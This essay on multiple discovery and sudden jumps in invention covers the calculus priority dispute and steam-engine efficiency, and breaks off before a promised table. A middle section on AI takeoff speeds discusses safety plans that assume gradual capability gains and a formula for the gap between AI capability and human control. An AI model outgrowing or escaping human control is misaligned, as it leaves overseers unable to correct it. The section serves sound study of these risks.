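# Multiple discovery, gradual accumulation and sudden jumps in the history of invention, and what they imply for AI progress

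## What is being claimed when an invention is called sudden?

On 17 December 1903 Orville Wright flew a powered machine 120 feet in 12 seconds near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, and the date has since been treated as the birth of the aeroplane. His brother Wilbur had written to the Smithsonian Institution on 30 May 1899 to ask for papers on flight, according to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*. The National Park Service's *Wright Brothers* reports that between the letter and the flight the brothers built a kite and three full-size gliders, tested some 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, and made almost 1,000 glides in the autumn of 1902 alone.

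Scholars have argued for well over a century about how to describe inventions that seem sudden. Most famous inventions rest on long earlier work, and in many cases several people reached the same result independently. Yet some of these inventions abruptly changed what people could do. Standard examples are the calculus, the steam engine, the telephone, the aeroplane and the nuclear chain reaction. Recently, people have also cited these examples in a dispute over whether artificial intelligence will improve gradually or suddenly.

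### Four claims behind one word

An author who calls an invention gradual may mean one of several things. The ideas behind it may have accumulated over a long time, so that the inventor combined or completed what others had left. Several people may have arrived at it independently, which makes any single date of invention look arbitrary. Performance, such as the distance flown or the work done by a bushel of coal, may have risen smoothly, with no leap at the moment of invention. Or the effects on trade, employment, warfare or health may have come by degrees.

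A historian would check these four claims against different records. Notebooks, letters and the contents of libraries help show where the ideas came from. To judge whether inventors worked independently, the historian needs dates and evidence of who had read or met whom. Checking a claim about performance takes a series of measurements from before and after the invention, and checking one about effects on society takes statistics on output, prices or deaths. Any of the four claims can be true while another is false, so good evidence on one may be no evidence on another.

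Suppose a flying machine can leave level ground only when its lift exceeds its weight. Over five years, its builders reach 80, 85, 90, 95 and then 101 per cent of the lift they need. Each design change is small and builds on the one before, but the machine flies no distance from level ground until the fifth year. The builders have then crossed a threshold, a value of some quantity at which a small further change produces a large change in what is possible. Their progress was smooth if measured by lift, but not if measured by distance flown.

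An invention can have more than one independent inventor and still be a sudden jump in performance. Suppose the owners of two workshops in different countries read the same scientific result in January, and by June each has independently built a battery that stores five times as much charge as any before it. The rival's success is a good reason to think that neither workshop was indispensable, but it has little bearing on whether performance rose suddenly or gradually. Progress can also be gradual when there is only one inventor. A clockmaker with no rivals or imitators might improve the accuracy of her clocks by one per cent a year for thirty years, and end with clocks about a third more accurate than her first.

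A sudden break in ideas can also occur without a jump in performance. An engine built on a wholly new principle may start out no better than the engines already in use and overtake them only after decades of adjustment.

An invention's effects on society also depend on factors such as cost, law and how long existing equipment lasts. If a new loom doubles a weaver's output but mill owners replace only a twentieth of their looms each year, the jump in performance takes two decades to spread through the trade. Conversely, the price of a machine might fall by a steady five per cent a year until it drops below the cost of hand labour, and every owner then orders one in the same season. The change would look sudden to the mill owners' town, even though the engineers had been cutting the cost at the same rate for years.

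### The lone inventor and the opposed account

In the familiar, heroic account of invention, an exceptional person sees what nobody else could and so gives the world something new. Thomas Carlyle, the Scottish essayist, made the general form of this argument in his 1840 lectures on heroism, which treated all of history as the work of great individuals. In the version taught in schools, Thomas Edison invents the light bulb in his laboratory, Alexander Graham Bell invents the telephone in his, and the Wright brothers invent the aeroplane in a bicycle shop.

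In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the American patent scholar Mark Lemley (2011) argues that patent law rests on this account, which he thinks is largely a myth. On the usual theory, he writes, a lone genius can solve problems that stump the experts, but will do so only for the reward of a patent, and this is why the law refuses to protect anything that would be obvious to an ordinary worker in the field.

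The American sociologist Robert Merton supplied much of the vocabulary for the opposed view in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He called a discovery made independently by two or more people a "multiple", and one made by only one person or team a "singleton". Multiples include cases where a scientist independently finds what someone else had found years earlier. For example, the eighteenth-century English natural philosopher Henry Cavendish left many results that remained unknown to others after his death, and later scientists found them for themselves.

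Merton thought discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem, whether because of social needs or developments within the science. In a 1961 paper, quoted in the University of Turku blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he went further and proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that look like singletons. He concluded that singletons are the cases that need special explanation. The hypothesis is bold and hard to refute, since a defender can always say that someone else would have made the same discovery later.

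Merton also accepted that some people are far more able than others. He described a scientific genius as equivalent to many lesser scientists, someone who speeds up discovery but is not indispensable to it. Much of his disagreement with the heroic view is therefore about timing.

A precursor is earlier work that supplied part of a later invention but was not itself that invention, as the unpowered glider was to the powered aeroplane. A long list of precursors supports the claim that ideas accumulated gradually, but it does not make the invention a multiple, which requires at least two inventors to reach the same result independently. It is hard to decide how similar two results must be to qualify as the same, and any count of multiples depends on that decision.

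Lemley separates two points in Merton's work more carefully than many who cite him. The first is that invention proceeds by incremental steps, and the second is that invention by only one person or group is rare. He connects them because people who build on the same earlier work are likely to reach the next step at about the same time. But his evidence that invention "is not a discontinuity" is a study by Wilfred Schoenmakers and Geert Duysters of 157 inventions, which found that they mostly extended existing knowledge. This finding concerns where the ideas came from, and an engine assembled entirely from familiar parts may still burn half as much coal as the most efficient earlier engine.

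IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011) argues that Lemley gets the facts wrong about Edison, the Wrights, James Watt's steam engine, George Selden's early automobile patent and the discovery of penicillin. It draws on patents and court decisions, which are good evidence of what an inventor claimed and when, though patents are also written to make a contribution look large. IPWatchdog serves the patent trade and has an interest in the answer. Each case still deserves checking, but even if the critique is right about who deserves credit in all of them, that would not settle whether performance jumped.

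### How to measure a jump

Calling an advance a jump requires a metric of progress and a record of that metric long enough to show a trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a research project that collected historical cases to judge the prospects for AI, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extrapolation. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years early the advance came.

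The project gives an example with invented numbers. A metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine now raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and since 5 years have passed, the machine has arrived 95 years early. If the old rate is *r* units a year and the metric has risen by *Δ* units in *t* years, the discontinuity is *Δ*/*r* − *t* years.

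If the old rate had been 40 units a year, the same machine would have been exactly on schedule, because five years at that rate also come to 200 units. A very large discontinuity may therefore reflect a modest improvement in a field that had barely been progressing. The size of the discontinuity also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. An analyst who treated the old rise of 2 units a year, from a level of 600, as compound growth of a third of one per cent a year would put the new machine about 81 years early instead of 95. Over longer gaps and with faster growth, the choice between a straight line and a curve can determine whether there is a discontinuity at all.

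AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it represents between 10 and 100 years of earlier progress and large if it represents 100 or more. It calls a discontinuity robust only if it departs clearly from a well-formed trend, and rightly admits that this judgement is subjective. If the trend rests on three old data points and a doubtful fourth, an apparent discontinuity of a thousand years may only reflect which records survived.

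The same project sorts metrics into four kinds, which helps separate performance from effects on society. Two kinds measure performance: technical metrics cover basic physical quantities, such as the intensity of a light source, and product metrics cover goods and services that people use, such as the cotton that one worker can clean in a day. Industry metrics, such as the total number of books printed, reflect both performance and demand. Societal metrics, such as deaths from syphilis, are even less directly tied to any single device. An advance can be a large discontinuity on one metric and have no visible effect on the others, so the claim that an invention "was a discontinuity" is incomplete without the metric.

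### Why the question matters for AI

In writing on AI, takeoff means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers call a takeoff slow or fast depending on how much warning and how many intermediate effects come before its end, and a slow one might still be quick by ordinary standards. The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why the difference matters. In a slow takeoff, people would see the change coming. They could test systems slightly below human level, learn from failures and bring in governments, but with many companies and states involved, nobody would be in charge of the outcome. In a fast takeoff, there would be little warning, and methods for keeping AI under control would have to be developed beforehand, without trial and error. But whoever built the first such system might alone decide how to use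 it.

AI safety plans already rely on assumptions about how suddenly capabilities will improve. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind would guard against severe harm from artificial general intelligence, which they define as a system that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not make large jumps while the inputs to them, chiefly computing power, data and research effort, grow fairly gradually. If so, developers can test their safeguards on each generation of systems and correct mistaken assumptions before the next. They think that if a single step led from present chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, developers would very likely have missed some major problem.

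They can accept some surprises, as long as these are rare, stay within a narrow skill and do not take a system from complete incapacity to reliable success in one step. They expect this partly because of the history of technology, including the cases that AI Impacts collected, from which they conclude that large jumps are rare in fields where many people are working hard to improve the metric.

However, AI Impacts measures historical progress against time, while the assumption made by Shah and colleagues is about progress relative to inputs. If a government multiplies the number of engineers on a problem by thirty, and progress is proportional to their number, then thirty ordinary years of progress arrive in one. That is a discontinuity of 29 years by the first measure and none by the second. A jump in the historical record therefore counts against the assumption only if the effort behind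 it did not jump too. Shah and colleagues accept that AI progress could accelerate through such an increase in effort once AI systems do much of the research, and that people might then have very little time to react.

Smooth progress may also give no warning if nobody is watching the measure on which it is smooth. Astral Codex Ten presents the case for the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a fast takeoff, using the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. The growth rate is the same in both years, but observers might identify the right metric only afterwards.

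Even a visible, gradual rise in capability can be dangerous if protective measures improve more slowly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses this as a gap, *G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*), between what AI systems can do and what people can do to control them. The gap widens whenever AI capability grows faster than control. If AI capability gained 4 units a year and control gained 3, from an equal start, the gap would be 10 units after a decade without any sudden jump. The formula makes the strong assumption that both quantities can be measured on one fixed scale, and the paper cautions that a widening gap does not prove that the gap is large or that control is inadequate.

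## Did Newton and Leibniz invent the calculus or complete it?

The Englishman Isaac Newton devised the calculus in 1665–66, and the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz devised it about nine years later. By then mathematicians had solved many particular cases of the two problems that the calculus handles, finding the tangent to a curve at a given point and finding the area under a curve. The tangent is the straight line that touches the curve at that point and shows how steeply it rises there. The two operations are now called differentiation and integration, and each undoes the other.

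### What earlier mathematicians had solved

In the third century BC Archimedes found the area of a segment of a parabola, the region between the curve and a straight line that cuts across it. He fitted the largest possible triangle into the segment, then smaller triangles into the gaps, and showed that each round of triangles adds a quarter of the area of the round before. The total approaches 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 of the area of the first triangle, and he proved that the segment can be neither larger nor smaller than that. It follows that the area under *y* = *x*² between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 is 1/3. This "method of exhaustion" is rigorous, but it requires a new construction and proof for each curve.

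Between the fourteenth and sixteenth centuries, Madhava and his successors in Kerala, in southern India, found infinite series for the sine, cosine and arctangent. One case of the arctangent series gives π/4 = 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …. The Scottish mathematician James Gregory found the arctangent series again in the early 1670s, and Leibniz found the series for π/4 in 1673 without knowing of Gregory's work. Historians have found no document showing that the Kerala results reached Europe.

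European mathematicians of the seventeenth century wanted a quicker method than exhaustion. In 1635 the Italian Bonaventura Cavalieri published a method that treats a plane figure as a stack of parallel lines, or "indivisibles", and compares two areas by comparing their lines at each height. He eventually showed that the area under *y* = *x*ⁿ between 0 and 1 is 1/(*n* + 1) for whole-number powers up to the ninth. John Wallis of Oxford extended the result to fractional powers in his *Arithmetica infinitorum* (1656), largely by assuming that the pattern in the known cases also held between them. Leibniz valued these results but objected to the lack of rigorous proof, according to *The Relation between Leibniz and Wallis* (Probst, 2018).

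Gregory and Isaac Barrow, a professor at Cambridge, then each proved that the tangent problem and the area problem are inverses of each other. Gregory published his proof in 1668 and Barrow in 1670. *Barrow and Leibniz on the fundamental theorem of the calculus* (2011) cites the historian Mordechai Feingold's finding that Barrow had almost finished his manuscript before he received Gregory's book, so the link between the two problems seems to have been itself a multiple discovery.

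Barrow's proof begins with a rising curve of height *y*. He draws a second curve whose height *z* at each point equals the area under the first curve up to that point. (He divides the area by a fixed length to draw it as a line.) He proves that the slope of the second curve at each point equals the height of the first. Roughly, this is because a short step *e* to the right adds a thin strip of area, about *y* high and *e* wide, so *z* grows by about *ye* and its slope is about *y*.

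Barrow also gave a proof without approximation. He drew a straight line of slope *y* through a point on the second curve. To the right of that point, the first curve is higher than *y*, so the area grows faster than the line rises. To the left, the first curve is lower than *y*, so the area shrinks more slowly than the line falls. The line therefore stays below the second curve on both sides and touches it only at the chosen point, which makes it the tangent. For example, the region under the line *y* = 2*x* from 0 to *x* is a triangle with area *x*², so by Barrow's theorem the curve *z* = *x*² has slope 2*x*.

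### One tangent by three methods

The French lawyer Pierre de Fermat could find that slope directly by the late 1630s. In modern symbols, suppose the tangent to *y* = *x*² at the point (*x*, *x*²) meets the horizontal axis a distance *t* to the left. By similar triangles, at a small distance *e* to the right of the point, the tangent has height *x*² + *x*²*e*/*t*. The curve there has height (*x* + *e*)² = *x*² + 2*xe* + *e*². Fermat treated the two heights as equal, although they differ slightly. Cancelling *x*² and dividing by *e* leaves *x*²/*t* = 2*x* + *e*. He then dropped the remaining *e* to get *x*²/*t* = 2*x*. The left side is the tangent's rise divided by its run, so the slope is 2*x*, which is 6 at *x* = 3.

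Newton thought of a curve as the path of a moving point. Hall (1980), in *Philosophers at War*, describes a draft of 13 November 1665 in which Newton took *x*, *y* and so on as distances that several bodies cover in the same time, and gave a rule for finding their velocities *p*, *q* and so on from the equation between the distances. He later called these velocities "fluxions". In a tiny time *o*, *x* grows by *po* and *y* grows by *qo*. For the parabola,

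*y* + *qo* = (*x* + *po*)² = *x*² + 2*xpo* + *p*²*o*².

Subtracting *y* = *x*² and dividing by *o* gives *q* = 2*xp* + *p*²*o*. Newton dropped the term that still contained *o*, leaving *q* = 2*xp*. The slope is the vertical velocity divided by the horizontal one, *q*/*p* = 2*x*.

Leibniz used no time or motion. He wrote d*x* for the difference between two neighbouring values of *x*, and d*y* for the corresponding difference in *y*. Then

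*y* + d*y* = (*x* + d*x*)² = *x*² + 2*x* d*x* + (d*x*)².

He argued that (d*x*)² is too small to count, so d*y* = 2*x* d*x* and the slope d*y*/d*x* is 2*x*.

The algebra is nearly the same in all three cases. Each man added a small quantity, expanded the square, cancelled what he could and discarded a remainder that was not quite zero. None of them could fully justify discarding it. Mathematicians did so only in the nineteenth century, when they defined the slope as the limit of the ratio as the small quantity shrinks toward zero. In that respect Newton and Leibniz left the calculus incomplete.

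### What the new methods added

Newton and Leibniz's advantage over Fermat was that their rules work on almost any formula. They added little to what Fermat could do with a parabola, but his procedure becomes laborious when an equation contains roots, because the user has to remove them first. Leibniz told Newton in 1677 that irrational quantities did not hinder his own method at all. For example, one can find the slope of *y* = √(1 + *x*²) without a diagram or a new idea by combining the rule for a square root, d√*u* = d*u*/(2√*u*), with the rule for a square, d(*x*²) = 2*x* d*x*. The result is d*y*/d*x* = *x*/√(1 + *x*²).

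Newton and Leibniz also used the inverse relation systematically to calculate areas. To find the area under *y* = *x*², we look for a curve whose slope is *x*². The rules give d(*x*³) = 3*x*² d*x*, so *x*³/3 has the required slope, and the area between 0 and 1 is 1/3. This short calculation gives Archimedes' result. Barrow had the theorem that justifies it, but he introduced the theorem modestly as one of "one or two theorems" of great generality and did not build a method of calculation on it.

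Leibniz's notation made some proofs almost automatic. A curve's subnormal is a length equal to the curve's height *y* multiplied by its slope. Barrow had proved geometrically that if one plots the subnormals as a new curve, the area under it equals half the square of the original curve's final height. *Barrow and Leibniz on the fundamental theorem of the calculus* points out that in Leibniz's notation the proof is the single line ∫ *y* (d*y*/d*x*) d*x* = ∫ *y* d*y* = *y*²/2. The two d*x*'s cancel as if they were ordinary numbers.

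Some contemporaries saw little new in the calculus. Jacob Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician who later did much to develop Leibniz's version, wrote in 1691 that anyone who had understood Barrow would almost certainly know Leibniz's discoveries, since they differed from Barrow's only in notation and in some shortening of the work. Wallis thought that Newton and Leibniz had done nothing fundamentally new and had only refined the accepted methods of finding areas. According to Probst, Leibniz replied that the older methods could produce only a limited part of what his calculus could.

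Modern historians have divided along similar lines. J. M. Child, who translated Barrow in 1916, called him the first inventor of the calculus and saw no theoretical difference between a geometrical calculus and an algebraic one. The mathematician Otto Toeplitz also credited Barrow with the fundamental theorem. D. T. Whiteside, the editor of Newton's mathematical papers, thought Barrow only a competent organiser of what others knew. If the invention is the theorem that tangents and areas are inverse problems, Gregory and Barrow published it first. But Leibniz's answer to Wallis is strong, because a procedure that lets an ordinary mathematician solve problems that once required someone of Fermat's ability is more than a tidier proof. The ideas accumulated gradually, while the range of problems solvable by rule seems to have widened quickly, though no historian has a series of measurements that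 would show how quickly.

### Two routes to the rules

Newton's surviving notebooks let historians follow his work almost month by month. Around Christmas 1664 he bought René Descartes's *Geometry*, which describes curves by equations, and borrowed Wallis's works. Hall reports that in the same winter Newton had the binomial series, which expands any power of a sum into a series. A few months later he could find derivatives, and by the summer of 1665 he understood that integration reverses differentiation, which neither Gregory nor Barrow had yet published. In October 1666 he gathered the results into an unfinished treatise.

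Newton printed none of it. In 1669 he wrote *De analysi*, a short account of his methods for infinite series, and Barrow passed word of it to John Collins, a London civil servant who kept mathematicians informed of one another's work. Newton wrote a longer treatise on fluxions in 1671, but it appeared only in 1736, after his death. He did not publish a full account of fluxions himself until 1704.

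Leibniz started from sums of numbers. In 1672, when he was new to Paris and to advanced mathematics, the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens asked him to add up the infinite series 1 + 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/10 + …, whose denominators are the triangular numbers. Leibniz noticed that the *n*th term equals the difference 2/*n* − 2/(*n* + 1), so in the sum every intermediate quantity cancels and only the first, 2, remains. He then applied the idea that adding up differences undoes taking them to curves, treating an area as a sum of very many thin strips and a tangent as a ratio of very small differences.

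By the end of October 1675 Leibniz was using the sign ∫, a long S for "sum", and soon afterwards d for a difference. On 27 November he recorded a simple case of the product rule, d(*xy*) = *x* d*y* + *y* d*x*. He published the differential calculus in 1684 in a short paper in the *Acta Eruditorum*, a Leipzig journal he had helped to found, and an account of integration in 1686.

Hall notes that nobody commented on Leibniz's 1684 paper for several years. The Edward Worth Library's *Newton and Leibniz* explains that Leibniz promoted his methods more actively than Newton did. He won over the Marquis de l'Hospital in France and the Bernoulli brothers in Basel, so most European mathematicians learned Leibniz's form of the calculus, even though Newton's came first.

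### The quarrel over priority

In 1676 Newton wrote two long letters for Leibniz and sent them to Henry Oldenburg, the secretary of the Royal Society. The first contained the binomial theorem and other results on series, mostly without proofs, and nothing about fluxions. It left London on 26 July and reached Leibniz on 16 August, and he answered the next day. When Wallis later printed the letter, he mistakenly gave the dispatch date as 6 July. Hall thinks this error helped Newton persuade himself that Leibniz had studied the letter for weeks before replying.

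In the second letter, finished in October, Newton praised Leibniz warmly and mentioned that he had a general method for tangents. He hid the principle in an anagram, a count of the letters in a Latin sentence, from which nobody could have learned the method. The letter stayed in London until May 1677 for lack of a safe carrier. Leibniz received it in June and replied with an open account of his own differential method. Newton acknowledged in his *Principia* of 1687 that Leibniz had made a similar discovery independently.

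The open accusations began more than a decade later. In 1699 Nicolas Fatio de Duillier, a Swiss mathematician close to Newton, declared in print that Newton had been first by many years and hinted that Leibniz had borrowed from him. Leibniz then offended Newton and his supporters with an anonymous review of Newton's 1704 work. Newton quotes the offending passage in a draft that The Newton Project has put online. It said that Newton used, and always had used, fluxions in place of Leibniz's differences, much as the Jesuit Honoré Fabri had substituted motions for Cavalieri's method. Since Fabri came after Cavalieri, Newton's supporters took the comparison as an accusation of copying.

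In 1710 the Scottish mathematician John Keill accused Leibniz of publishing Newton's method under another name and with other symbols. Leibniz, a fellow of the Royal Society, asked it for redress. In a letter dated 4 March 1711, he complained to Hans Sloane, the Society's secretary, about Fatio's public accusations. When Keill kept up the attack, Leibniz wrote to Sloane again on 29 December and asked to defend himself before a tribunal.

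The committee that the Society appointed in 1712 never asked Leibniz for his account. It declared Newton the first inventor and found that Keill had done Leibniz no injury. Newton, who was then the Society's president, prepared the committee's published volume, the *Commercium Epistolicum*, which came out early in 1713 with a selection of old letters as evidence. He also wrote the long, favourable "Account" of the volume that appeared anonymously in the Society's journal in 1715, and his papers still contain a *Draft of part of the "Account of the Commercium Epistolicum"*. Leibniz, too, circulated an unsigned sheet in 1713, which endorsed the opinion of Jacob Bernoulli's brother Johann that Newton was the plagiarist. Leibniz died in 1716, and both men's supporters continued the dispute.

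The committee was probably right that Newton came first. The harder question was whether Leibniz had plagiarized him, which depended on what Leibniz had seen and when.

### What could Leibniz have seen?

Leibniz did see Newton's unpublished work. According to *The Newton Leibniz Priority Dispute*, Collins showed him *De analysi* without Newton's knowledge when Leibniz revisited London in the autumn of 1676. In 1849 the German scholar C. I. Gerhardt found extracts from it in Leibniz's handwriting. Newton had long suspected something like this. In a draft among his papers in the Cambridge Digital Library, he argued that Leibniz must have wanted to see the work after reading about it in Newton's second letter. In another draft, published by The Newton Project, he claimed that Leibniz saw the second letter in London in October 1676, which contradicts Hall's account of when Leibniz received it.

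The chronology is the best evidence against plagiarism. Leibniz was using the new notation, and had a case of the product rule, about a year before Collins showed him *De analysi*. *The Newton Leibniz Priority Dispute* dates the general power rule, d(*x*ⁿ) = *nx*ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*, to the autumn he saw *De analysi*, but that rule follows from repeated use of the product rule. For example, taking *x*³ as *x* times *x*² gives *x* · 2*x* d*x* + *x*² d*x* = 3*x*² d*x*, and higher powers follow the same pattern.

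Older histories suggest that Leibniz could have seen Newton's *De analysi* earlier, through the German mathematician Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, who may have had a copy when he came to Paris from England in 1675. Critics have also accused Leibniz of altering and backdating some of his notes. The case for independence is therefore stronger because it does not depend on any single date. Leibniz's manuscripts from 1672 onwards contain false starts, slips of calculation and repeated attempts at the same problem, and they progress from sums and differences of numbers to sums and differences on curves. Newton worked from motion and infinite series. If Leibniz had been copying *De analysi*, he would have had little reason to produce years of clumsier work that led in a different direction.

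Leibniz also often rediscovered known results because he read too little. Pietro Mengoli had published the sum of the triangular-number series in 1650, before Leibniz found it. When Leibniz described his method of differences in London in 1673, the mathematician John Pell told him that a Frenchman had already found it and that it was in print. Hall is certain that Newton and Leibniz discovered the calculus independently, and describes Leibniz as more inclined to rediscover than to read.

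It is harder to show that Leibniz owed nothing to Barrow. Pell referred him to Barrow's lectures during the 1673 visit, as the encyclopaedia article *Leibniz* recounts, and Leibniz bought a copy. He later insisted that the lectures had not helped him, and credited Blaise Pascal with the "characteristic triangle", the tiny right-angled triangle whose sides are d*x*, d*y* and a short piece of the curve. Barrow's book contains the same triangle, and Child thought the resemblance was enough to "hang a man". The German historians Dietrich Mahnke and Joseph Hofmann examined Leibniz's manuscripts and concluded that he had worked independently.

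*Barrow and Leibniz on the fundamental theorem of the calculus* shows that the geometrical proof of the theorem that Leibniz published in 1693 closely resembles Barrow's, and that notes in Leibniz's copy of Barrow's book prove he had read a late part of it by 1676. This is good evidence that Leibniz used Barrow's work without credit when he wrote up the theorem, but weaker evidence about how he discovered the calculus eighteen years earlier. Some of his notes on Barrow's diagrams use the sign ∫, so he must have written those after he had begun developing the calculus.

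Leibniz's manuscript of August 1673 raises a more serious doubt about his independence. It contains a theorem equivalent to one of Barrow's on tangents and areas, and Leibniz wrote it some months after buying Barrow's book. He could have derived the theorem from his own earlier work on small triangles or read it in Barrow, and the surviving papers do not show which. His independence of Newton is therefore much better established than his independence of Barrow.

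### Were they one invention?

Newton and Leibniz thought about curves in different ways. Newton's fluxions are finite speeds in an imagined flow of time, while Leibniz's differentials are infinitely small differences. The historian Ivor Grattan-Guinness considered the methods so different that the quarrel over priority made no sense, but his fellow historian Niccolò Guicciardini emphasises that users could translate each algorithm into the other. Newton took much the same view as Guicciardini, writing anonymously in 1712 that his "moments" and Leibniz's differences "differ only in the names they gave things". Newton's early papers support this view. Hall reports that in 1665 Newton first explored differences almost as Leibniz later would, and only then turned to fluxions.

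Guicciardini's standard seems better for deciding whether the calculus was a multiple discovery. A mathematician who knew either method could solve largely the same problems by largely the same steps. If different underlying imagery were enough to make two inventions distinct, very few inventions in any field would count as multiples.

Hall says Huygens, Gregory and Fatio nearly discovered the calculus, and guesses that perhaps half of all mathematical work in the first seventy years of the seventeenth century contributed to it in some way. Hofmann lists nine mathematicians who knew the characteristic triangle before Barrow published it. Each kept it to himself because it gave him an advantage over his rivals. Such secrecy produces multiple discoveries, because people cannot build on a hidden result and have to find it again.

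But Newton and Leibniz started from some of the same work. Both learned from Descartes to describe curves by equations. Both studied the *Arithmetica infinitorum*, Newton in the winter of 1664–65 and Leibniz, as Probst shows, from about 1674. Leibniz had also received some of Newton's series from Oldenburg by the spring of 1675. He learned from them that such results were possible, which is useful to know when choosing a problem to work on, although the series did not explain fluxions.

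Two mathematicians can therefore work without copying each other and still not be statistically independent. Suppose there is an even chance that the right books exist, and that each mathematician has an 80 per cent chance of finding the calculus with them and no chance without them. Each then has a 40 per cent chance overall. If their successes were statistically independent, both would succeed 16 per cent of the time, but both succeed 32 per cent of the time because the same books help them both. That Newton and Leibniz both succeeded is good evidence that the step was within reach of a very able reader of Descartes and Wallis, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone would have taken it if Descartes and Wallis had not written. The series for π/4 is a cleaner test, since Madhava's school and Leibniz shared no recent books, but their shared discovery was a single series and not a general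 method.

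## How much more efficient did each steam engine become?

Historians can measure the progress of the steam engine far better than that of the calculus, because coal was usually an engine's largest running cost and many owners recorded how much they used. Between 1712 and 1844, the work the best engines did per pound of coal rose about 24-fold. Engineers achieved much of this by finding where engines wasted heat and reducing the waste. How sudden the progress looks depends on which engines one compares.

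### How four engines lost heat

Mines dug below the water table flood unless they are pumped, and in the late seventeenth century English mines lacked good pumps. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698. Its operator let steam into a closed iron vessel, then poured cold water over the outside. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, so atmospheric pressure pushed water up a pipe into the vessel. Fresh steam then forced this water out through a second pipe. Nuvolari (2004), in *The Making of Steam Power Technology*, reports that each of these two lifts raised the water only 20 to 30 feet in practice. Much of each new charge of steam condensed on the cold iron and water before it could push any water out.

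Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth, built a more practical engine in 1712. The French scientist Denis Papin had described a precursor in 1690, with a piston that rose when water boiled beneath it and fell when the steam condensed. Papin's single tube served as boiler, cylinder and condenser, and could not repeat its stroke unaided. Newcomen put the boiler in a separate vessel. He hung the piston from one end of a rocking beam and the pump rods from the other. The weight of the rods pulled the piston up while steam filled the cylinder below it. A valve then closed, and a jet of cold water condensed the steam. The atmosphere pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum, which raised the pump rods. But the jet also cooled the cylinder, so the next charge of steam had to heat the metal again.

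James Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, studied this loss while repairing a model of Newcomen's engine. If he used little cold water, the cylinder stayed hot, but some of the water boiled in the partial vacuum and the new steam resisted the piston. Using more water improved the vacuum but cooled the cylinder. In 1765 he thought of letting the steam rush into a second vessel and condensing it there. This separate condenser could stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot. Watt also closed the top of the cylinder and pushed the piston down with steam instead of air.

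Watt's early engines still wasted steam, because they filled the cylinder at nearly constant pressure and sent the steam to the condenser before it had expanded much. Richard Trevithick's engine of 1812, the first of the Cornish type, used steam at a much higher pressure. Later Cornish engines typically used about 40 pounds per square inch. The inlet valve closed early, sometimes after only a tenth of the stroke, and the expanding steam pushed the piston the rest of the way. But the steam cooled as it expanded, which also cooled the cylinder walls, and some of the next charge condensed on them.

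In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot published an explanation of why hotter steam can make an engine more efficient. In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at absolute temperature *T*₁ and discards it at *T*₀ can turn at most (*T*₁ − *T*₀)/*T*₁ of the heat into work. If the condenser is at 40 °C (313 K), the limit is 16 per cent for steam at 100 °C (373 K). It rises to 25 per cent for steam at 40 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, which is at about 142 °C (415 K). Carnot's book had no effect on engineering practice at the time, so the Cornish engineers made their improvements without his theory.

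### Measuring the work done by a bushel of coal

Watt's measure of efficiency, duty, is how many pounds of water an engine raises one foot by burning one bushel of coal. Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844) prints the report of a 1778 trial that shows how to calculate it. Two Newcomen engines at Poldice mine in Cornwall worked pumps 17 inches wide, with a stroke of 5½ feet, and raised water 348 feet. Each stroke could lift about 540 lb of water through that height, or about 188,000 foot-pounds. The engines made 8,640 strokes a day for 61 days and burned 14,080 bushels. Dividing the total work by the bushels burned gives a duty of about 7.04 million. This assumes that the pumps filled completely, so any leak would make the true figure lower.

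Engineers usually rated engines that did not pump water by the pounds of coal they burned per horsepower-hour. Watt fixed one horsepower at 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, or 1.98 million an hour. An engine that burns 17.6 lb of coal per horsepower-hour therefore does 112,500 foot-pounds of work per pound of coal. If a bushel weighs 84 lb, the engine's duty is 9.45 million foot-pounds per bushel.

Thermal efficiency is the share of the coal's heat that an engine turns into work. Nuvolari gives the economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann's rule that, with coal of average quality, each million of duty corresponds to about 0.15 per cent thermal efficiency. A duty of 9.45 million therefore corresponds to about 1.4 per cent.

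A bushel is a measure of volume, so its weight varied with the coal. It weighed 84 lb for Newcastle coal and 94 lb for the Welsh coal burned in Cornwall. An engine that did the same work per pound of coal in both places would have had a 12 per cent higher duty in Cornwall. Welsh coal was also high quality, so von Tunzelmann's rule probably overstates the thermal efficiency of Cornish engines.

### The record from Newcomen to the turbine

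In 1769 the English engineer John Smeaton surveyed 15 Newcomen engines near Newcastle. Their duty averaged 5.59 million, according to Pole, and ranged from 3.22 million to 7.44 million. Smeaton then built an experimental engine and changed one part at a time. An engine he built in 1772 with the improved proportions had a duty of 9.45 million.

Other figures come from Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine*, which draws on a book by the economic historian Robert Allen, and from Technics History's *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam*. The figure for modern turbines comes from Visualizing Energy's *Maximum efficiencies of engines and turbines, 1700-2000*. The table below lists the best engines of each period, as far as the records allow. All duties are per 84-lb bushel, which lowers the Cornish figures by about a tenth. The ratio and growth columns compare each engine with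 the one above it.

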